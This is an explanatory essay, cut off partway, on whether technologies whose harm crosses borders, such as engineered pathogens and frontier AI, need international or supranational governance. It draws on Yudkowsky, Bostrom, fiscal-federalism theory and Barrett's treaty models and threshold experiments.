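# Do technologies that can kill people on the other side of the world need supranational control?

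## What is the argument for governing some technologies above the national level?

Most rules about technology are local, meaning they apply only within one city, province or country. National regulators license medicines, aircraft and power stations, and cities decide where people may smoke. But since the 1940s, scientists, philosophers and campaigners have argued that local rules fail for a small class of technologies that can kill people in countries where nobody uses them.

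Nuclear weapons were the first technology that people argued should be governed above the national level. Many scientists of the wartime Manhattan Project wanted international control of atomic energy but did not get it. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) describes the more limited oversight that governments accepted. In 1957 they created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee civilian nuclear power, and since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 the agency has also investigated states that might be using power programmes as cover for weapons. As genetic tools spread, people also argued for governing engineered pathogens above the national level. The newest and most disputed case is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

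The argument concerns distant bystanders, people whom a technology can harm even though they do not use it, live near it or have any say in its rules. Economists would call their exposure a cross-border externality, meaning that an activity in one country imposes a cost or risk on people in other countries, who have not agreed to it and are not compensated.

### The three-step rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (13 April 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people. He argues that the level at which a product should be governed depends on whom it can kill. If it endangers only customers who understand the risks, the matter is, by strong default, between them and the company. If it might kill someone nearby, as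 cigarette smoke might, he considers it a regional matter. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks it should be handled through international negotiations and treaties.

The middle step can allow disagreement because people can move. If one city bans smoking in bars and another permits it, residents can choose between them. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a world built on this idea. Groups with incompatible values start their own communities with their own charters, and a central government called UniGov guarantees free passage out to anyone who dislikes the rules. But UniGov also has an army, and one of its jobs is to stop communities whose carbon emissions threaten the others, since people can't escape those emissions by moving.

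Being able to leave gives people only partial protection, even from regional harms. Alexander worries about children, who may not know that they can leave, and a bar worker who needs the wage is not much freer to go. When a technology can kill people on the other side of the world, leaving protects no one. In Yudkowsky's example, if large AI datacentres were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the machine that kills people everywhere else, so moving to a city that had banned datacentres would not help. Voting would not protect people outside Iceland either, because a resident of Lagos cannot vote out the Icelandic minister responsible for the datacentres.

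When supporters of a national ban on new datacentres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he told them that an AI in another country could take their jobs or kill them just as easily as one in their own. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already worked out a fuller version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to care.

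Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states cannot watch their territory closely enough to stop every individual or small group from acting illegally. Second, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money and power, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population,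 that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- Type 1, "easy nukes". Destruction becomes too easy. Suppose that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Among billions of people, hundreds would each destroy a city.
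- Type 2a, "safe first strike". Powerful actors acquire strong reasons to use destructive power. Suppose that submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whichever nuclear state struck first would survive.
- Type 2b, "worse global warming". Very many actors each do a little damage that adds up to catastrophe. Suppose that ordinary emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.
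- Type 0, "surprising strangelets". A technology carries a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with it. Suppose that a physics experiment began converting the planet into an exotic form of matter.

A comparison Bostrom makes within Type 1 shows the link to borders most clearly. In both cases, five semi-skilled people work for a year. If they produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable at all. If they produce a pathogen that can kill billions in a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years. The skill and effort are the same, but only the pathogen can spread across borders after its release.

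He concludes from this that if such a weapon existed, the world could not accept even one state that lacked the means to prevent its misuse. This would apply even to a state with a respectable reason for lacking them, such as a constitutional right to privacy that rules out the necessary surveillance. However well governed it was in other respects, such a state would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, but it would impose a far larger risk on others.

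### The argument in four premises

Put together, the two versions give an argument of this form:

1. The harm from some technologies reaches distant bystanders.
2. A rule confined to one place cannot stop that harm.
3. Nothing short of rules that many or all countries share can stop it.
4. Engineered pandemics are the clearest case, and frontier AI resembles them in the relevant ways.

If all four hold, countries need shared rules for engineered pathogens and for frontier AI.

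Few people dispute the first premise for pathogens. Michael Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, points to the influenza of 1918–20, which killed about 50 million people and was limited only by the number of hosts it could reach. Hughes, following the computer scientist Bill Joy, identifies the mechanism as self-replication: a plague, unlike a gun, makes more of itself wherever it lands. Joy expected future robots and microscopic machines to do the same, though on much thinner evidence.

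The second premise holds in a weaker form than the one Yudkowsky gives it. Blocking one coal-fired power station keeps its carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, but he thinks shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death. His view rests on two claims. The first is that other companies would take over the work if a government ruined one AI company, because buyers want more AI chips than Nvidia, the main supplier, can make, and would buy the chips that company no longer could. The second is that one success anywhere is enough to kill everyone.

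If *n* independent projects each have a probability *p* of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As Bostrom notes of unilateral action in general, this tends to one as the number of actors grows. With twenty projects and *p* at 1 per cent, the total risk is 18.2 per cent, and permanently closing one project lowers it to 17.4 per cent, a nearly proportional cut. With *p* at 50 per cent, the total stays above 99.999 per cent whether nineteen projects run or twenty. A local rule is therefore close to useless if the work relocates or if each project is very likely to end in disaster, and Yudkowsky believes both. Someone who puts the odds for each project much lower, and who doubts that a closed project would reopen abroad, should expect one country's strict rules to make everybody somewhat safer. Those rules still could not bring the total risk down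 to a tolerable level while the other nineteen projects continued, and this is enough to support the argument for supranational control.

Others apply the second and third premises to AI without Yudkowsky's certainty of doom. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a global risk. The paper calls this the "barrel effect", after a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. The comparison fits viruses, because a single careless laboratory could release one. Whether it fits AI depends on how many countries could build a dangerous system, since a regulatory gap in a country without the chips or the engineers would not yet pose that risk.

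Bostrom reaches the third premise by elimination. He considers giving up dangerous research, changing what people want, keeping secrets, restricting materials, deterring offenders and taking more care, and finds that each helps in some cases but none is a general solution. Other scientists can rediscover what is kept secret, and deterrence does not work on people who accept their own destruction. He suggests that even halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether the next weapon would need a thousand such people or only one. The remaining options are much stronger policing within states and much stronger coordination between them. He wants both for the pandemic weapon, since individuals do the harm and some governments may choose not to stop them. He also doubts that the world can wait until the danger is plain, because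 agreements take years or decades to negotiate and controls may be needed soon after a clear warning, or even before one.

This argument by elimination is strongest when the form of the danger is unknown. For a particular technology, one of the partial measures might be enough, and Bostrom himself calls restricting materials and equipment a great way to mitigate some kinds of threat. Anyone who relies on premise 3 therefore has to defend it separately for each technology, considering its ingredients, its suppliers and the possible defences against it.

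Premise 4 is the most contested. In 2023 many leading AI experts signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures are evidence of how seriously informed people take the danger, but not that the harm would spread as a virus does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on catastrophic AI risk as coming mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments, with little real-world exposure and an uncertain likelihood. Pandemics, by contrast, have a long record of deaths.

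The two dangers also differ in who would cause them. Bostrom's pandemic weapon is a Type 1 problem, in which a malicious few do the damage. The companies in Yudkowsky's account want nobody dead but press on because rivals would overtake them. That is closer to Type 2a, and Bostrom lists AI among the possible sources of that type. He gives the example of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists checked in 1942 whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. Had they instead found a 1 per cent chance, and needed ten more years of study to settle the matter, the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would not wait. Frontier AI could therefore need different rules from pathogens even if it is just as dangerous, because the task is to restrain a few large, visible developers rather than to watch everyone with access to a biology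 bench.

### Why distance is not enough

Yudkowsky's rule sorts technologies by how far away their victims stand. Four cases put that to the test.

He uses second-hand smoke as an example, and the rule works well for it. The smoke thins out within metres, so towns can have different smoking policies without harming one another. Smoke from a large smelter can travel much further. In the *Trail Smelter* case, a tribunal had to settle a dispute between the United States and Canada over fumes that had crossed the border.

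Distance alone is too broad a test for supranational control. A car's carbon dioxide mixes into the whole atmosphere, so the test would make every drive a matter for treaties, even though no single drive does measurable harm. The damage comes from total emissions, which fits Bostrom's Type 2b. Emissions take time to build up, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it matters little if a few escape enforcement. States can therefore agree on a total and leave each other free to choose between fuel taxes, railways and electric cars.

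A reactor ten kilometres from a border is a regional matter by Yudkowsky's test, but the region lies in two countries, and many of the people at risk have no vote on the reactor's safety rules. International law already treats harm that crosses a border as an international matter, whatever the distance. The *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, cover harm in another state "whether or not the States concerned share a common border". They set out the no-harm rule, which requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously damage other states. A state that the activity might affect has a right to take part in managing the risk but cannot veto the project. The two governments can settle the matter between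 them, perhaps with a few others downwind.

The last case is a laboratory that stores a pandemic virus. It may run for decades without an accident, but an accident could kill people in every country. The Commission's commentary discusses a similar case, a stockpile of weapons. Storing weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in war, but explosives carry an inherent risk of a disastrous accident.

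The laboratory differs from the car in the combination of how severe the possible harm is and how probable it is. The Commission bases its threshold on the same combination. Its articles cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but not a very low probability of harm that is only significant. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, and states have to tolerate effects that are less than significant. The Institute of International Law (2025) also combined severity and probability in a resolution on the environment beyond national jurisdiction.

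Even a very unlikely event can warrant regulation if it would kill enough people. With about 8 billion people alive, an event at Bostrom's 15 per cent line would kill 1.2 billion. If its probability is one in a million per year, the expected toll is 1,200 deaths a year, comparable to a steady harm that any government would regulate. Hughes reports that the physicist Arthur Compton reasoned similarly about whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton thought it better to lose the war to the Nazis than to accept a risk of three in a million or more, which meant that a few Americans were choosing an acceptable risk for everyone on Earth.

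Without such a threshold, the argument would cover far too much. Yudkowsky points out that a foreign datacentre can put people out of work as well as kill them. A foreign car factory can also put people out of work, but few people would want a treaty to govern every factory. The Commission excludes such cases by requiring physical consequences and leaving out the effects of monetary and socio-economic policy. Alexander gives a political reason for caution. He argues that once indirect harms count, almost anything can qualify as a harm to someone, the arguments never end, and the stronger party decides.

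Under the amended rule, a technology needs rules above the national level when the combined probability and severity of its harm to people outside the regulating country are high enough. The countries that share the rules should be those the harm can reach or come from, which means two or three countries for the reactor and every country for the virus. The rule doesn't specify who should estimate the risk. The Commission's standard is the risk that a properly informed observer would have seen. This works tolerably for reactors, which have long operating records, but it doesn't settle whose estimate to use when informed observers disagree about a technology's risk by orders of magnitude.

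### Treaties, superpowers and world agencies

"Above the national level" can mean several things.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule | A city, province or country | People and firms inside that jurisdiction | A city's ban on datacentres |
| Extraterritorial rule | One country, usually through its control of a market, a supplier or a product | People and firms abroad who need what that country controls | A refusal to export AI chips to countries without similar safety rules |
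| Intergovernmental agreement | States, by commitments to each other | The states that join, which carry it out through their own laws | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Supranational authority | A body with power over states | States, even when they disagree with the particular decision | The UN Security Council, whose Resolution 1540 requires all states to keep technologies of mass destruction from non-state groups |

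Yudkowsky asks for an intergovernmental agreement under which states would gather the chips for large AI systems into a limited number of supervised datacentres. This is weaker than a supranational authority because each state decides whether to join. He argues that a ban on superintelligence would not need a worldwide tyranny, since states greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without making anyone obey the IAEA in daily life.

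His treaty, however, would be enforced even against countries that never signed it. If North Korea stole chips, built an unmonitored datacentre and ignored all diplomacy, he would have the treaty's members destroy the building with conventional weapons. The treaty is an ordinary agreement among its members, but a non-member would face a rule that others had made and would enforce militarily, with no body to which it could appeal. Its position would be closer to that of a state under someone else's extraterritorial law.

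Bostrom is less strict about the form global governance should take. He argues that any arrangement that could reliably solve the most serious coordination problems would be sufficient. In theory, this could be a single superpower, if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He leaves open whether global governance would be good overall, given its dangers.

Hughes goes furthest towards supranational control. He argues that self-regulation by nation-states is inadequate and that the threats require transnational agencies with the power to verify and enforce, backed by compelling sanctions. He concedes that states have shown little willingness to create a force that could impose world law. Bess hopes for a revitalised United Nations, built up in small steps over a century. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky,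 accepts that a global agency for AI may be necessary but says it must be limited to one task, and attributes the IAEA's success to such a limit. Its other model is UniGov, which it describes as having the single task of protecting the right to leave. But the UniGov in Alexander's thought experiment has a broader mandate, since it also prevents wars, stops pollution, polices broadcasts between communities, supervises the raising of children and adjusts taxes.

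The four premises support rules that apply wherever the danger can arise, but they do not show that a single body must make or enforce those rules. A treaty, a cartel of chip suppliers or a hegemon would satisfy the premises equally well if it worked. The case for Hughes's agencies also needs a fifth premise, that governments will fail if left to write and police the rules among themselves, because each government answers to its own citizens and not to the people abroad whom it puts at risk.

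## Why would separate governments leave a shared danger uncontrolled?

Since the 1950s, economists in a field called fiscal federalism have studied a domestic version of this problem. They ask which level of government should handle which task, and what goes wrong when one town's decisions affect the next. Their answers help to show when a government will neglect its neighbours and when its own interests will make it protect them. The answers do not apply unchanged to nations, because every town has a national government above it and no nation has anything comparable.

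### Matching the government to the harm

The case for local decisions starts with Charles Tiebout, an American economist who argued in 1956 that people show what they want from government by moving. Some towns offer good schools and high taxes, others offer neither, and households choose between them. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reviews the research and finds mixed evidence. People do move into areas where toxic pollution has fallen, but one study found that communities had grown more alike over time, when sorting should have made them more different. Like Alexander's archipelago, the model works only for harms that stay in one place.

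The economist Mancur Olson proposed in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969) that, when harms spread, a government's boundaries should match the area its policy affects. Lars Feld, in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, describes the principle as requiring that the same people benefit from a public service, pay for it and decide on it. A government that covers too small an area ignores the outsiders it affects, and one that covers too large an area makes people pay for services that don't reach them.

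In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates formalised the case for local control as the decentralisation theorem. If a service benefits only the people of one jurisdiction, and the local government can supply it as cheaply as the national one, then letting each jurisdiction choose its own level is at least as good as imposing one uniform level on all of them, and better if their needs differ. Anyone who wants to centralise must therefore show that one of these two assumptions fails. The first fails when a service also benefits people elsewhere, which economists call a spillover. A town that counts only its own residents' benefits will spend too little on such services, including safety.

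Even then, local governments can keep the task. Oates's remedy was a matching grant, by which the national government pays part of the bill, and a larger part when more of the benefit goes to outsiders. Without such grants, local control is better when spillovers are weak, because each place gets what suits it, and central control is better when they are strong, according to a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate that Agrawal and colleagues describe. Oates argues in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* that the real issue is which tasks suit which level of government, not whether to centralise in general. No world treasury can tax countries and return the money as matching grants, so national governments have to arrange any such payments among themselves.

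European Union law has a similar test, called subsidiarity. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, where the Union lacks exclusive power, it may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. A cross-border externality is evidence that the states will fall short, but not proof, since they might manage by agreement. Even if they would handle a danger badly, someone still has to show that the higher body would do better.

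### When one country will act alone

Suppose that a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. Any country could remove the risk completely for everyone by taking a precaution that costs $1 billion a year. The world as a whole would gain $9 billion a year on average.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and prevents $10 billion a year in harm worldwide. A country that would bear 1 per cent of that harm would save only $100 million by paying for the precaution itself, so it would decline. In a world of a hundred such countries, none would pay, even though the total benefit is ten times the cost. But a country that would bear 25 per cent of the harm would save $2.5 billion. It would gain $1.5 billion even if no other country contributed, so it would act alone and the others would be protected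 for free.

In this example, a government will control the danger on its own if its country would bear more than 10 per cent of the harm. The large country's government does so even though three-quarters of the harm would fall on foreigners, because the benefit to its own people is reason enough. A large cross-border externality therefore doesn't prove that the world needs common rules. The need also depends on the share of the harm that the most exposed country would bear.

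A country's size depends on what one counts. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would be well above the line if the losses were economic and proportional to output. But it has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If the harm were deaths spread evenly across the world's population, and every death counted the same, only China and India would be above the line.

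A worse disaster also lowers the share of the losses a country must face before it gains by acting alone. At $100 trillion, a country with a 1 per cent share would break even, and if the losses were any higher it would gain. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) argues that if the possible losses were so extreme that further precautions were always worth their cost, every country should want to put its economy on a war footing against the threat, whether or not the others joined in. A government that believed a technology could kill everybody would therefore have ample selfish reason to act, at least on its own territory. The size of the danger doesn't by itself explain why a government would neglect it. There must be a further reason, either that the government doubts the estimate, that its own precautions cannot remove the danger, or that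 it fears a rival who would not stop.

The example also assumes that taking a precaution means spending money, when often it means giving up something profitable. A large country has more to lose from a disaster, but if it leads the industry involved, it may have more to gain from carrying on, so its size no longer guarantees that it will take the precaution.

### Paying a neighbour to be careful

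Now suppose only one country can take the precaution, because the dangerous plant is on its territory, and that it would bear 1 per cent of the harm. Left to itself, it will do nothing, because the precaution would leave it $900 million a year worse off, even though the other countries together would gain $9.9 billion.

Ronald Coase's argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) suggests that one side should offer to pay the other, since any payment between $900 million and $9.9 billion leaves both better off. Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, the parties will reach an efficient deal whether the law initially permits the harm or forbids it. The law then affects who pays whom, but not whether the plant becomes safe.

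Some formal models support him. Agrawal and colleagues describe one by Dietmar Wellisch in which communities voluntarily pay each other enough to bring public services to the efficient level, despite spillovers and without a central government. But they regard it as an exception to the general rule. It builds on an earlier model in which two communities pay each other, partly to discourage unwanted migration. That situation bears little resemblance to a world of some 200 states with guarded borders.

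How well a bargain works among many countries again depends on their size. If one country other than the host bears 25 per cent of the harm, it gains $2.5 billion from the precaution and would pay the $900 million by itself. If none bears more than 5 per cent, none gains more than $500 million, so at least two must contribute, and each would do best if the others paid. The countries also have to agree on the odds. If the potential payers put the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, the precaution would be worth only $99 million to them in total, less than the $900 million needed, and no deal would be possible even if the host made a sincere offer.

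A bargain must also last. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) contrasts states with firms, which can write a lawful agreement into a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. The countries that pay for a safer plant have no such court. They pay every year and have to trust the host to keep its promise, even though their inspectors may be unable to enter the country. Paying also gives other governments a reason to look dangerous, since a state that was careful all along receives nothing.

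Governments cannot bargain with an unknown person who wants to release a virus, and the apocalyptic residual in Bostrom's Type 1 would refuse payment. Governments can negotiate only with the state where that person lives, which may want to help but lack the police or laboratory inspectors to do so.

### The lowest wall

Most shared dangers call for precautions in many places, not just one. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed how much depends on how those efforts combine. He imagined a low-lying island whose citizens each own a wedge of land and build the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody. This is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

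Barrett and another economist, Todd Sandler, later applied this way of thinking to relations between states. Smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because as long as one country still had the virus, every other country had to keep vaccinating. Carbon emissions are an additive problem, because only their total matters. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one success saves everyone and a second adds nothing.

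These differences change what a government gains by leaving the work to others. In a best-shot problem, the country with the 25 per cent share gains enough to do the job itself. In an additive problem, governments are tempted to free-ride, but the effort can still succeed if some do. With the sea wall, no citizen gains by building higher than the lowest stretch or by leaving a gap, which would flood their own land too. Countries that care equally about safety and can afford it should therefore match one another without being forced. A country may still leave a gap if it cannot afford its section or cares less about floods. If money is the obstacle, the cheapest solution may be for richer countries to pay for the missing wall, which requires no authority over anyone.

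Accidents follow this pattern more loosely, because they depend on luck as well as care. Suppose that 50 countries can each cause a disaster, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent, in a single year and more than 99 per cent over a decade. For the group's yearly risk to fall to 1 per cent, each country would have to average no more than about one disaster in 5,000 years.

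As with the twenty projects in the earlier example, making one of the 50 countries perfectly safe lowers the total risk only slightly. But if one country slips to 80 per cent reliability, the yearly risk rises from 39.5 to 51.1 per cent. Perfect safety in half the countries would cut the risk to 22.2 per cent, whereas raising half of Hirshleifer's sea wall would achieve nothing. Calling every shared danger a weakest-link problem therefore overstates the case for universal rules. The arithmetic supports covering every country that can cause the disaster, starting with the least reliable.

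### When everyone means well

One actor can endanger the rest through well-meaning misjudgment as well as carelessness. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse". In their scenario, several actors can each take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. The step happens if even one of them judges in favour, so the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. An article in Angle Journal compares this to an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value.

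The chance that someone approves a harmful step rises quickly with the number of actors judging it independently. Suppose the step's harm equals the typical error (one standard deviation) in actors' estimates of its value. A single actor will wrongly approve it about 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one approves is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. These figures assume that no actor is reckless or malicious and that their estimates are correct on average.

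Cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere could become a case of this kind. According to Angle Journal, scientists estimated that an initial programme would cost a few billion dollars, which many countries and hundreds of very rich individuals could afford. A country that expects hurricanes every year might sincerely conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, and its decision would change the weather everywhere. Similarly, Bostrom suggests that if a government banned research into an easy way of making nuclear weapons, somebody might publish the secret because they believed the ban did more harm than good.

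Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity". If others could have taken the same step but held back, an actor should treat their restraint as evidence against it, and lean towards what the group as a whole would decide. This doesn't require a world authority, but actors do have to recognise that they are in this situation. Giving every country a veto would be a poor substitute, because the most pessimistic country would block many steps worth taking.

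The Angle Journal article suggests dividing the path to a dangerous capability into stages, with closer scrutiny at each one. If a country breaks an early rule, the others then have time to respond before it can cause a disaster. According to the article, this works only when there are few groups to watch and their programmes are too large to hide. The approach would suit a national sulphate programme much better than a small team with cheap equipment.

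### Treaties that no court enforces

Governments can also negotiate, and a catastrophe that would hurt all of them gives them a reason to. Barrett has studied whether that reason is strong enough. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so the treaty must be self-enforcing. This means that no member gains by leaving, no outsider gains by joining, and the members don't want to change the terms once they see who has joined.

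Such a treaty relies on the threat that if one country leaves, the others will stop cooperating too. In his 1998 paper, Barrett asks when the others would actually carry out that threat. To illustrate the difficulty using the simplest form of his model, suppose each country that controls a danger spends $10 billion, and its effort gives every country, including itself, $3 billion worth of protection.

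In a treaty of four countries, each pays $10 billion and receives $12 billion of protection, so it is $2 billion better off. If one leaves, the other three would get only $9 billion of protection each for the same money. Their threat to stop paying is therefore credible, and the country thinking of leaving stays. In a treaty of ten, each country is $20 billion better off. If one leaves, the other nine are still $17 billion better off each if they continue, so they have no reason to stop. The country that left receives $27 billion of protection and pays nothing. Every member can see this, and the treaty collapses because the remaining members would lose too much by abandoning it to punish a country that leaves.

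Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among all of the world's roughly 200 countries only when the total gains are small. In the same model, a treaty that cost 200 countries $10 billion each could hold only if each country's net gain was no more than about $50 million. He assumes that countries are identical, although real ones differ, and he says little about treaties that achieve only part of what is possible. In the example, four of the ten countries could still keep a treaty among themselves while the other six benefited without contributing.

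States mostly keep the treaties they sign. Barrett cites the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who attribute this to states avoiding treaties that would demand much of them. In Barrett's own model, the main difficulty is getting countries to join and stay. A member that cheats can do the others no more harm than one that withdraws, so a treaty strong enough to prevent withdrawal can also prevent cheating.

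### Would the fear of catastrophe be enough?

The 1998 model assumes that each extra effort brings a similar extra benefit, but some catastrophes have a threshold. Barrett's 2013 paper shows that if countries know exactly how much they must do to avoid disaster, and the disaster is much worse than the cost of avoiding it, no country gains by doing less than its share once the others are doing theirs. Countries then only need to agree on who does what, which treaties do well. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that the incentive depends on confidence in others, since a large emitter will cut its emissions if it expects enough others to do the same.

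Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which six players each had €40 and had to raise €120 between them. If they failed, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left. Half of the ten groups failed, which he blames on a rule against communicating. A treaty could have told each player to give €20 and keep €20. If one player had refused to sign, the best response for the other five would have been to give €84 between them. The sixth could then have paid the missing €36 and kept €4, or paid nothing and faced a 90 per cent chance of losing all €40, which also leaves €4 on average. Since signing would have left that player with €20, refusing would have been the worse choice.

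*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the danger point required, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and announced how many chips they intended to buy, but neither figure was binding. The experimenters did not tell the students that the game was about the climate.

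Twenty groups knew that the danger point was 150 chips. In half of them, the loss was €15 per student, and in the other half it was a random amount between €10 and €20. Eighteen groups reached 150, and uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

The other 20 groups knew only that the danger point lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. All 20 suffered the loss. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four each had at most a 20 per cent chance. On average, the 20 groups bought fewer than 80 chips, about half as many as the groups that knew the danger point. They had proposed higher targets than those groups and promised slightly less than their targets, but then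 bought about half of what they had promised.

The explanation is what an extra €1 chip is worth to its buyer. If the danger point is known to be 150 and the group has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. The group as a whole gets back €2 from the same chip, so its members should all keep buying, but each buyer loses €0.80 per chip.

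In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five degrees of uncertainty about the tipping point, testing each on 100 students in ten groups. The loss from crossing the tipping point was always €15. Their model predicts that cooperation will collapse once the range of possible tipping points is wider than about 16 chips, because an extra chip is then worth less to its buyer than it costs.

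| Where the danger point could lie | Value of a decisive or extra €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 |

In the 145-to-155 condition, the six groups that were not certain to escape each had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. Widening the range by five chips at either end eliminated every success. But the cut-off depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, a loss of €100 would make each extra chip worth buying even if the danger point could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. In theory, then, a large enough loss can sustain cooperation despite an uncertain threshold, provided that the players believe in the loss, so the experiments do not show that uncertainty defeats cooperation against every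 catastrophe.

Governments also meet repeatedly, while these students bought their chips only once. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds, so players could see whether the others were keeping their word. Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, on average, compared with 42 per cent for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132. They had a 61 per cent chance, although with ten groups in each condition the improvement could have been luck.

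A later experiment with 750 people suggests that groups may fail to avert a shared danger even when they know the threshold, if reaching it is expensive. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports that every group succeeded when the threshold was known and reaching it took half of the group's money. When it took three-quarters, 64 per cent succeeded. When the threshold was uncertain but averaged three-quarters, 28 per cent of groups contributed that much.

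Students playing for small sums are a weak guide to governments, which have voters, armies and unequal shares of the harm. The games also leave out rivalry, since no player could gain from another's loss. They fit emissions better than pandemics, because the players must reach a combined total, whereas one laboratory could start a pandemic however much all the others had spent on safety. Nobody yet knows how capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe, so a treaty that relied on fear of that threshold would resemble the games with the widest range of possible thresholds.

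When a natural threat is not clear enough to make countries cooperate, Barrett and Dannenberg propose writing a threat into the treaty. Members can refuse to trade in certain goods with non-members, as they did under the ozone treaty. A country that would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would gain by free-riding will want to join, as long as it expects the others to join too. Members enforce such a treaty through their own customs officers, so they don't need a higher authority.

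## How well do national and international rules cover engineered pathogens?

An engineered pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other disease-causing organism that people have built or altered in a laboratory. Before one could harm anyone abroad, somebody would have to fund the work, obtain the genetic material and house the organism. The organism would then have to escape and spread faster than health officials could respond. National governments write nearly all the rules that exist for each stage, and many of those rules apply only to laboratories that take government money.

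### Funding the research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. Scientists use it to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. The disputed experiments are those that could make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more people.

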